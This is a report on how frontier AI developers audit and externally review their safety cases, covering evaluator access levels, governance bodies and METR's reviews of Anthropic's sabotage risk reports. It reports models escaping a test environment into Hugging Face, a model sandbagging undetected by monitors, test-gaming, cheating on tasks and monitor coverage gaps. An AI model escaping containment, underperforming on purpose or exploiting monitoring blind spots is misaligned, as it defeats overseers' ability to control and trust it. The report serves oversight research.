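*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest treatment of this subject for AI developers. It was written partly for companies that have signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code requires each signatory to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that the company manages its most serious risks adequately, but it doesn't specify who does this or how. At the end of 2025, Gomez, Buick and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at AI developers went beyond model tests and security certificates. Their ratings of the options are informed judgments based on auditing standards and the experience of other industries, not findings from working AI audit teams.

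The company has to choose what to audit. A *model-level* audit examines the model itself, such as whether tests of dangerous capabilities reflect its real behaviour. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the evidence goes out of date fastest, and collecting it requires scarce specialists and can delay a release. A *system-level* audit examines what surrounds the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. It can show whether the company would notice a user getting round the model's safeguards, but not how often users succeed. A *governance-level* audit examines who makes decisions and on what information. It costs least and stays valid longest, but a company with well-documented oversight can still have failing controls. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 when attackers exploited known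 flaws it had not patched.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that the filters had been off for those chats for eleven months. An auditor who tested only how well the filters worked could have passed them. To catch the problem, someone had to compare where the filters should have been running with where they were running.

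The company must then decide who does the auditing. An in-house team knows the company, can follow up its findings for years and keeps sensitive material inside the company, but outsiders may see its work as the company checking itself. A fully outsourced team looks more independent and can start quickly, but it knows less about the systems, has to be sent sensitive material and may also be selling consultancy to the company. Companies can change arrangements as they grow. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later shared it with an outside provider, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

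Gomez and colleagues prefer *co-sourcing*, in which a chief audit executive inside the company plans the work and brings in specialists. They rate it well on both independence and expertise. That rating seems too high for one version they describe, in which only the chief audit executive sees the most sensitive evidence and the specialists rely on written answers and checklists. The specialists then lend their reputation to a conclusion without having inspected the most important evidence for it.

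Companies have to decide how often to revise the audit plan and how often to examine each area in it. The professional standards require auditors to reassess risks at least once a year, and the guidance recommends reviewing the plan quarterly. Companies typically audit their high-risk areas annually, but AI developers have been releasing major models about every 110 days, so three releases could pass between audits. Anthropic's filters could have been off for the whole eleven months without an annual audit falling due.

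Auditing every quarter would shorten that gap, but a formal audit takes several weeks and occupies the safety staff whose work it examines. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious incident. For sudden problems they suggest an unscheduled review of six to eight weeks, which offers only limited assurance and would still take up 40 to 50 per cent of the time between major releases. *Continuous auditing*, in which software tests the controls all the time, finds problems soonest and takes the least staff time, but it is expensive to build, and someone has to audit the software. For the coding agent, a program could easily confirm that each merged change has a matching record from the automated checks, but not that the owner understood the case before approving it.

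The last choice concerns access. Internal auditors normally expect to see everything they need. AI developers hold some material, above all the *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), that could do great harm if it leaked. Gomez and colleagues divide the information into four kinds. For the coding agent they would work out as follows:

| Kind of information | Example for the coding agent | What the auditor cannot tell without it |
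|---|---|---|
| Structural | Who may grant or withdraw merge rights | Who is accountable for the decision |
| Procedural | Instructions for running the automated checks | Whether the checks are well designed |
| Operational | Interviews with engineers and records of past outages | Whether people follow the instructions under pressure |
| Technical | Test logs, system settings and, at the extreme, model weights | Whether the checks ran, and what the agent did |

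Both the risk of a leak and the value of the evidence increase down the table. A company can reduce the risk with secure rooms, different levels of access for different auditors, and short, monitored sessions. If it still has to withhold technical material, the auditor should offer only limited assurance and explain which conclusions are weaker as a result. In the example, the auditor needs the logs and settings far more than the weights, and the danger of leaked weights does not justify withholding the logs.

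### What developers have in place

Anthropic has published the clearest example of an internal team reviewing a safety argument. Anthropic (2025) asked its Alignment Stress-Testing team for a written review of its pilot sabotage report. It showed the team all the text it later removed from the public version and asked the team to comment on whether the removals were appropriate. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the report's lead author describes the team as independent and says it had all the same information as the authors and checked their facts. The team agreed that the risk was very low but had doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. METR (2025), which reviewed the report from outside, received an unredacted draft of the team's critique.

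The pilot tested the quality of the review but not its power to change decisions, because the model, Claude Opus 4, was already in use and Anthropic stated that no decision under its policy depended on the report. The report's main draft dates from 20 August 2025 and its final version from 26 October. The revisions made in response to both reviews mostly described the existing situation more clearly rather than adding safeguards. The team has continued this work with a review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) received a draft of that review.

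Under the policy Anthropic adopted in July 2026, internal experts draft each risk report and colleagues comment on its weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They send the report, the comments and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, only after they have decided. Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes an Anthropic announcement from April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board.

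The board and the trust must approve a report in advance only if the decision to proceed relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. GovAI describes this as extra oversight for special cases. The requirement applies when the company would be most tempted to excuse itself, but it leaves two executives to catch ordinary misjudgments. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) also gave the trust the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers.

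OpenAI has a stronger committee at board level. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and senior leadership can accept or reject them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. When OpenAI made the committee an independent body under the computer scientist Zico Kolter, it arranged for company leaders to brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and gave the committee authority, along with the full board, to delay a release.

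The committee now belongs to the nonprofit foundation that oversees the company, and has used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's recent restructuring, quotes Kolter's court testimony that the committee formally asked for a delay twice, and on many other occasions held up a model by asking for more information before its final review. He also testified that the company had not resisted. This is good evidence that the committee's power is real, though the public does not know which models were involved or what worried the committee.

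| Body | What it sees | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team | The full pilot report, including text removed from the public version | No, it advises |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The risk report and comments from reviewers | Yes, they take the decision |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same material, normally after the decision | The policy requires their approval only in cases that rest on marginal risk |
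| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Evidence on capabilities and safeguards | No, leadership can reject its advice |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Briefings from company leaders | Yes |

Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, plans for dealing with a model that reached a warning threshold went to internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, for approval. Under Meta's framework of the same month, a leadership team decided whether to ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve the release.

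### Independence under pressure

The people inside a company who see the evidence best tend to have the least freedom to act on it, because management can cut their team's budget or disband it. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team in August 2026 and moved the work into other groups. The team had tested whether OpenAI's models could help with biological or cyber attacks. The new groups may test just as well, but the episode shows how freely managers can reorganize the teams that check their products.

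Gomez and colleagues propose that the head of internal audit report directly to the board or its audit committee, and that auditors be shielded from incentives tied to releases. Engineers who move into audit should also wait before examining controls they helped design. These measures protect auditors from managers but not from a board with conflicts of interest. When Not For Private Gain examined OpenAI's arrangement in September 2026, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Two recently appointed directors ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked on AI standards for the US government, to its board and to the committee. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so the committee now has a second member with some distance from the business.

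A board committee also depends on what the company tells it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". An internal server crashed on 4 July, and the company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. Monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the break-in. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff.

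The case for internal audit is strongest here, because full-time auditors with access to incident records could have taken the June warning to the committee without waiting for a briefing. The company's rules also have to cover internal use of its models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties in California and Europe, applies mainly to models it has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, when a model might get round human oversight. The older *Preparedness Framework* covers more internal use, but its text predates the agreement that lets the committee halt a deployment. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting that framework in August.

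Deadlines also weaken challengers, though less visibly. Anthropic's pilot report spent about two months in review and revision, more than half of a typical interval between major models. Reviewers who first see a case a week before launch have no time for a review of that length. Anthropic's risk reports do not have to accompany each new model. This relieves some of the time pressure on the people writing them, but a model can be in use before the next full report covers it. The company partly fills this gap by analyzing significantly more capable models separately. For the coding agent, the simplest remedy would be a rule withholding merge rights until the challenger has signed, so that the team seeking approval bears the consequences of any delay.

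Staff whose objections are ignored may need a way to report them without going through their managers. Anthropic lets employees report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. A board member can receive complaints about the officer. The board gets a summary of reports every quarter, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect people who report and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees see each final risk report in full and could notice a false statement.

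The channel works better for reporting broken rules than bad reasoning. AIWI, an organisation that follows whistleblowing at AI companies, notes that Anthropic's procedure covers suspected breaches of the scaling policy and leaves other misconduct to separate policies. An employee who finds that a required test was never run can use the channel, but one who thinks the test proves much less than the report claims may not be able to, because the company has followed its procedure. That objection belongs in the internal comments on the report, which go first to the two executives who approve it.

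Some employees can also take their concerns to the government. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has protected certain employees of frontier developers who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and normally share the reports with their directors and officers each quarter. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger must be catastrophic as the law defines it. A billing engineer at the retailer who notices that the coding agent is sending out wrong invoices would meet neither condition and would have to rely on the retailer's own auditors to listen.

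## What an outside reviewer needs to see

Unlike the company's own auditors, an outside reviewer sees only what the company agrees to show, so what the reviewer can conclude depends heavily on what the two sides agree to before the review starts.

A reviewer who has only the company's text can reject a safety case but can seldom endorse one, because ruling out faults takes more access than finding one. Barrett and colleagues found serious weaknesses in Google DeepMind's case using only published documents, but they could not have determined by reading alone whether the monitoring around Gemini 2.5 Pro worked.

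### The parts of access

Most outside testers have worked through a model's ordinary interface, sending requests and reading the replies. This *black-box* access can reveal dangerous abilities before release, but testers can try only a tiny share of the possible requests. The results therefore depend on the methods testers use to bring out the model's abilities, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

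Safeguards can also hide what the underlying model is able to do. Suppose a reviewer asks the coding agent to hide a back door in the billing code, and it refuses. The refusal does not show how well the agent would do it if somebody got around its safety training. To find out, the reviewer needs a *helpful-only* version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the power to switch off the filters on its inputs and outputs. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) recommends testing models with and without safeguards. Tests without them show the most a model could do, and tests with them show how much risk remains.

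Reviewers also want the raw *chain of thought*, the working that a model writes out before it answers. It can help them tell whether a model was unable to do a task or deliberately underperformed. This evidence is getting weaker. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that OpenAI's Astra model is much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning. When testers prompted Astra to underperform, it could do so undetected, even by monitors designed to catch this.

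A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. Suppose that when the coding agent's change fails a check, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting to edit the check instead of its own code. A reviewer with black-box access would have to repeat the situation about 1,000 times, on average, to see this happen once. A reviewer who can read the probabilities might estimate the risk from a single run, at least where one or two tokens decide what the agent does next.

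Reading these probabilities is a form of *grey-box* access, which can also include training the model further on the reviewer's own data. *White-box* access lets the reviewer read and change all the model's *activations*, the intermediate values it computes. For example, a reviewer could look for a pattern of activations that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress that pattern, and see whether the agent's behaviour gets worse.

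Besides information about the model, the reviewer needs to know what went into the training, which helps show whether the model had already seen the test tasks. The test logs must include abandoned and failed runs as well as the ones the company reports. The reviewer needs monitoring records and incident reports to see what the agent did in live use. The safety case should be unredacted, because a redaction may hide an assumption that the rest of the case depends on.

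Even a well-informed reviewer can examine the wrong thing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor reaches a correct finding about one component and wrongly extends it to the whole company. An auditor might test the coding agent sold to customers while the company's engineers use a version with wider permissions. Or the company might connect a new tool the week after the audit, which changes how the same model behaves. The reviewer therefore needs a list of the versions in use and a way to confirm that the tested version is the one running.

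Some of the most useful information is not in any document. An engineer who was on call during the last outage knows whether the team reversed the bad change within the hour or spent forty minutes looking for someone with the password. The engineer is more likely to tell a reviewer this in private than with a manager in the room. Charnock and colleagues note that staff may tell on-site reviewers about concerns they have not raised with management. They list this as a risk to the developer, but it is also a strong reason for the reviewer to ask for interviews.

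Finally, the reviewer needs enough time and computing power to use everything else. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. By the earlier arithmetic, a reviewer needs about 3,000 clean test tasks to show that the coding agent writes a harmful change no more than once in 1,000. If each task takes 20 minutes and the company lets the reviewer run ten at once, the tests alone must run continuously for more than four days. Reading records also takes time and computing power. When METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, they planned two days on site but spent six, and their AI-assisted analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing credits.

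### Three levels of evaluator access

Charnock and colleagues' January 2026 paper on expanding access combines model access, information and time into three levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the levels listed before it.

| Level | What the evaluator sees | Time | Confidence it supports | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Several versions of the model, including one without safety training; raw reasoning; an outline of the training topics; the instructions and tools the model works with; how well its safeguards perform | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance; likely to find only obvious problems | A minor update, or a model that poses low systemic risk |
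| AL2 (grey-box) | Token probabilities; further training on the evaluator's data; detailed settings; a full description of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | More targeted and reliable results | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 (white-box) | All activations; direct access to the filters; a detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate results | A step change in capability, when the decision to deploy depends on the results |

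Charnock and colleagues designed the levels to fit the European Union's code of practice and took the figure of 20 business days from it. The week of access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too short for AL1. Charnock and colleagues considered AL2 clearly feasible for developers, because it was unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably handle any that remained. Developers had already offered outsiders several parts of AL2 at various times. As far as the team knew in January, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

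These levels suit someone testing whether a model could help build a weapon. They are less useful to someone reviewing a safety case, because even AL3 does not include the company's safety argument or interviews with its staff. A reviewer could inspect every number inside the coding agent's model without learning how the company got from its test results to its decision on merge rights.

### Four levels of assurance

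Brundage and colleagues start from the conclusion and ask how sure an auditor can be about the company as a whole. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are also cumulative.

| Level | What the auditor sees | For how long | Confidence it supports | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through an interface, raw reasoning, some internal information and a few key staff | A few weeks to a few months | The auditor found no glaring problems, but relied heavily on the company's word | All frontier developers, as a baseline |
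| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems, unredacted safety cases, past incidents, decision records and interviews across departments | Months at least | Practice matches policy in the areas examined, if the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, training data, records of computing use, and authority to examine anything | Several years | The conclusion is highly likely to be true, and the auditor would catch most concealment | Nobody yet; early pilots at the leading companies |
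| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware itself, and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Continuously | The conclusion holds even if a well-resourced company tries to cheat | Nobody yet; possibly for verifying international agreements |

They define frontier developers as companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. They suggest that "most advanced" could cover, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best at the time. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

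For a safety case, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing through an interface found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor reads the safety case and verifies most or all of it, repeats a sample of the company's tests, and uses statistical signatures to check that the audited model is the one in use. This would expose carelessness and selective reporting, but not a system that the company had deliberately not disclosed.

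Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. The lower estimates may already be out of date for reviews that involve reading many transcripts, given the cost of the computing alone that METR and Redwood Research used in one short investigation.

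The two scales are easy to confuse, and their levels do not match. For instance, AAL-1 includes the model's raw scores for each possible next token, while Charnock and colleagues do not include token probabilities until AL2. A company that reports "level 1 access" therefore has to say which scale it is using.

### Matching access to the claim

A safety case contains several kinds of claim, and a reviewer can check some with much less access than others. For the coding agent, the minimum access needed is roughly as follows.

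| Claim | Least sufficient access | What could go wrong with less |
|---|---|---|
| A test score: the agent completed 600 tasks in a row without a harmful change | The tasks, the scoring rules, logs of every run, and an ordinary interface to the same version with enough computing power to repeat a sample | The company might have reported its one clean batch out of 20 |
| No test-gaming: the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it | Raw reasoning, grey-box access, and records of live work to compare with the tests; white-box access if the decision rests on this claim | A careful agent and one that recognises tests would get the same score |
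| Monitoring coverage: monitors see every change the agent makes | The live monitoring system, the rules that decide what it checks, and a sample of the agent's activity from all routes | The company's coverage figure might leave out the riskiest work |
| Compliance with internal rules: the agent got merge rights only after the checks stopped 95 per cent of planted faults | Dated test results, permission logs, decision records and private interviews; no access to the model | Someone might have granted the rights first and completed the paperwork later |

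Test scores are the easiest to confirm, and outside evaluators have mostly done this work. The same interface gives them little help in checking for test-gaming. In April 2025, METR published a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. Uuk quotes METR's warnings that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited access to information important for interpreting the results. METR could report what o3 had done, but readers could not treat that as the upper limit of o3's abilities, which a safety case based on the model's inability to cause harm would have needed.

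Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning. That access would have improved METR's chances but not guaranteed success, and it would help less with newer models such as Astra. For the coding agent, the comparison with live work is probably the most valuable item in that row. If harmful changes are several times more common in live work than in tests of similar difficulty, something is wrong with the tests, whether or not the agent's reasoning mentions them.

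METR's access has improved a lot since then. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes work with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with specific non-public information such as how the companies themselves use those models.

A reviewer needs a different kind of access to check monitoring coverage, because coverage depends on how the company's systems fit together. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of internal traffic. But Charnock and colleagues point out in the paper on embedded assessments that the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An average gives little information about where the gaps are. If monitors missed 0.1 per cent of the coding agent's 1,000 changes a day, they would miss about one a day. That might not matter if the missed changes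 were a random sample, but if they were all emergency fixes, which engineers make in a hurry, the company would be missing the changes it most needed to monitor.

While working inside Anthropic, METR found that a change to one software setting caused the company's systems to misclassify an agent's activity, making a monitor much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A reviewer with only a diagram of the monitoring system and a table of coverage figures would almost certainly have missed it.

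Checking whether a company followed its internal rules requires the least technical access. If the approval for merge rights is dated 3 March and the test results are dated 5 March, a reviewer can see that the approval came first without knowing anything about activations. But the company has to hand over the original records, because anyone summarizing them later would probably write only that the team had met the threshold.

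A reviewer of the whole case needs everything in the table, plus the unredacted argument. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, that means at least AAL-2. A company that offers less can still get a useful check of its test scores, so long as nobody presents the check as a review of the safety case.

### The case for showing less

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, accepts that outside assessments can be valuable but wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary. That minimum depends on the task. An assessor who repeats the company's tests may need the model and a description of the methods, while one who designs new tests usually needs more hands-on use of the model. For a full review of a safety argument, the Forum recommends comprehensive documentation.

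Theft of the weights is the most serious concern. A thief can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring, and the company cannot get the weights back. Researchers have shown that someone with enough access to a model's internal values can sometimes reconstruct parts of it, so white-box access can increase the danger even if the reviewer never receives a copy. Token probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and design.

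Developers also want to protect trade secrets, such as how they select training data. A reviewer who works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a detailed description of a safeguard could help somebody defeat it, and transcripts of biological tests may contain hazardous information. Repeating a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and few people have both skill in testing AI and expertise in fields such as biosecurity.

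Reviews can also delay a release, though the Forum puts little emphasis on this. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that developers may keep changing a model during the 20 days before release, so reviewers may finish assessing a version that the company no longer plans to use.

These drawbacks are real, and "the minimum necessary" is a reasonable principle, but the company under review usually decides what is necessary. In the coding agent's case, a manager might sincerely believe that the reviewer doesn't need the logs of abandoned test runs. The Forum also concedes that documents describe how a system is meant to work and give limited insight into how it performs under stress. This weakens any argument that documents are enough to check claims about live systems.

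A fairer rule would require the developer to justify each refusal. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose that reviewers get any further information they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to withhold it, in which case it should tell them the reason. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion about anything a company withholds without adequate justification, as financial auditors may do.

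### Showing more without losing control

Most of the security objections concern material leaving the company's premises, so one answer is for reviewers to work on site. They can use the company's computers in a locked room, with accounts that let them read but not copy and that expire when the review ends. Inspectors from the European Central Bank already work in secured offices at the bank under inspection, with read-only access to its systems. In American patent disputes, experts examine the other side's source code on its secured computers, take no copies away and have every session logged. A developer can similarly protect weights by letting reviewers run white-box tests on its own servers, so that the weights never leave them.

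Working on site also creates a smaller risk, since reviewers may overhear conversations or see projects unrelated to the review. The company can seat them away from other teams and screen what they take out. Contracts can also bar them from joining a competitor for a time, just as some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues observe that with strong enough restrictions, reviewers could in some respects be less likely to pass on secrets than the company's own employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival. They propose giving reviewers access close to an employee's, which Anthropic's chief executive has promised to provide.

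Companies can also disclose material in stages. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. For the coding agent, the whole team might read the safety case and the test logs, while two members examine the rules that determine which changes the monitors check. Those two could then tell their colleagues whether the rules leave a gap without explaining how to exploit it. This works only if the two know enough to judge the rules and are free to say when they can't reach a conclusion.

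Reviewers also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them in advance could, deliberately or not, train its model to pass. The secure environment should therefore prevent the company from watching the tests. Technical tools may eventually protect both sides' secrets. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried one with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a chip whose contents outsiders cannot read. So far the trials have involved only small systems not in commercial use.

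Cost and delay are harder to remove. Standard contracts save negotiating time, and a liaison inside the company can find documents and people quickly. Reviewers who already know the systems can start sooner when there is a new model or an incident. But skilled reviewers are scarce, and working inside one developer leaves them less time for other work.

### The reviewer's own security

Some material will still end up on reviewers' own computers, and attackers know this. In August, METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. A fault in the AI-written software silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked an agent for its access key to a developer's public models, got it, and over three weeks used up credits worth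 about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use models heavily and the developer had given it the credits for free.

In May, attackers probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished evaluation results. The database was not supposed to contain anything sensitive, but it included some outputs from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR saw no sign that they discovered the flaw or reached any non-public data.

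METR sorts its data into four grades of sensitivity and puts barriers around the top two. The highest grade covers developers' business secrets, such as model designs, release dates and internal incidents. The next includes hidden reasoning and models without their usual safeguards, which a reviewer needs to look for test-gaming. The barriers limited the damage in March because the researcher had no access to sensitive material, but in May some sensitive outputs were already outside them. METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems, hired a security lead and set up alerts for unusual use of its access keys.

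METR wrote the account itself, although a security firm checked its findings on the March incident. The account supports the Frontier Model Forum's view that assessors should show they can protect sensitive material before they receive it. It also strengthens the case for on-site work, because transcripts that stay in the developer's building cannot leak from a database at METR.

### A minimum standard for access and independence

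Developers and reviewers have mostly negotiated access case by case, in unpublished contracts. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to set a minimum standard with *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes AEF-1, which METR staff contributed to, as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Version 1 is dated 4 December 2025, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) still cited that version in November 2026.

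AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". According to the January paper by Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 also recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant, the system's standing instructions and known vulnerabilities, information about its training, and the company's existing test results. If customers can train the model further on their own data, evaluators should be able to do so too.

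This rightly ties access to the claim under examination, but it leaves plenty of room for disagreement about what is "sufficient". Charnock and colleagues note that AEF-1 does not specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access. A company and a reviewer could both agree to it and still argue about whether a check for test-gaming requires the raw reasoning. They would do better to list each claim and the access it needs before the review starts, and to publish that list with the results.

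Outsiders also have trouble telling whether anyone has met the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to a set of evaluation projects, but had to judge access and independence from outward signs because the contract terms were confidential. AEF-1 also fit some of those projects imperfectly, since it is designed for outside evaluations of developers' systems. The most useful terms for a published review to disclose would be what the reviewer asked for but did not get, and who had the final say over the text.

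## What reviewers found with the confidential report

Most public evidence about how well confidential risk reports stand up to outside review comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic. Between October 2025 and October 2026, METR reviewed four of Anthropic's risk assessments. Each time it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but it often found the argument less convincing. In one case it accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that was not in the report.

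METR can reach a split verdict like that because, for each main claim, it usually asks whether the company presented the information clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees. It also grades its objections. A *critical* issue makes METR disagree with the report's main conclusion, a *significant* one raises real doubt about a claim without overturning that conclusion, and a *minor* one is very unlikely to matter. METR recorded no critical issues in the first three reviews.

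### The 2025 pilot on sabotage

Anthropic's pilot report covered nine ways that sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic gave three general reasons for thinking the risk was very low: the models were unreliable on complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, they could not reliably hide their reasoning on such tasks, and they were unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

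According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full text of the report, sample data from its earlier tests of the models' tendencies, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a capability threshold. METR also interviewed key employees. Early on, METR listed the assumptions it expected the argument to depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm them. It followed up on some answers, asking, for example, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist of assumptions.

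The review was most useful to outsiders where Anthropic had removed information from the public version. Part of the case was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessors, and the evidence included an estimate of how much more *effective compute* (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) Anthropic had used to train it. Competitors would like to know that figure. METR saw it, agreed that Anthropic should withhold it, and persuaded Anthropic to mention in the public version that it had shared such an estimate, so readers who can't check the figure at least know that an outsider has seen it.

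METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. A model probably has to write out its reasoning to plan something elaborate, and a monitor can read it. But a simple thought, such as "this looks like a test, so behave", may not need to be written out. METR therefore believed that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. It considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

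Some of the smaller objections show that a critical reader can find weak arguments even when the conclusion is right. Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 into following malicious instructions as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, because a gullible model may still be capable. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would have little reason to pretend to be weak, since the company would then use it less and give it fewer chances to do harm. METR replied that such a model might be willing to wait for a better opportunity.

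METR's review was useful even though the model was already in use. An earlier draft listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version lists three significant and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic dealt with many of them. METR also said its questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

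### Claude Opus 4.6

METR next reviewed a similar report on a more capable model. Anthropic sent METR two drafts, on 11 February and 3 March 2026, and METR published a review of each. METR recommends the first review to readers because it covers the report as Anthropic originally wrote it.

Anthropic again claimed that the risk of the model's misaligned actions leading to catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* explains that two of the four supporting claims depend on each other. One was that Anthropic's alignment assessment, a collection of tests and investigations of how the model tends to behave, had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals. METR agreed with that claim. The other was that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. METR marked itself "uncertain" about this, and that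 doubt makes the lack of evidence much less reassuring, as it did for the coding agent's tests.

METR had two reasons for its doubt. It expected that models could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour, such as cheating on tasks, that the assessment had not caught. None of it was severe, but if the assessment missed this, it may have missed more serious misbehaviour too.

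For this review METR received a version with the five redacted passages restored and answers to more than two dozen questions. The answers eased some of its concerns and increased others. Anthropic had scanned its training exercises for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of them, and that staff had looked through the unscanned ones and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR reduced that issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in a test of whether the model could slip a suspicious side task into ordinary work unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than the report suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the result but slightly more worried about errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

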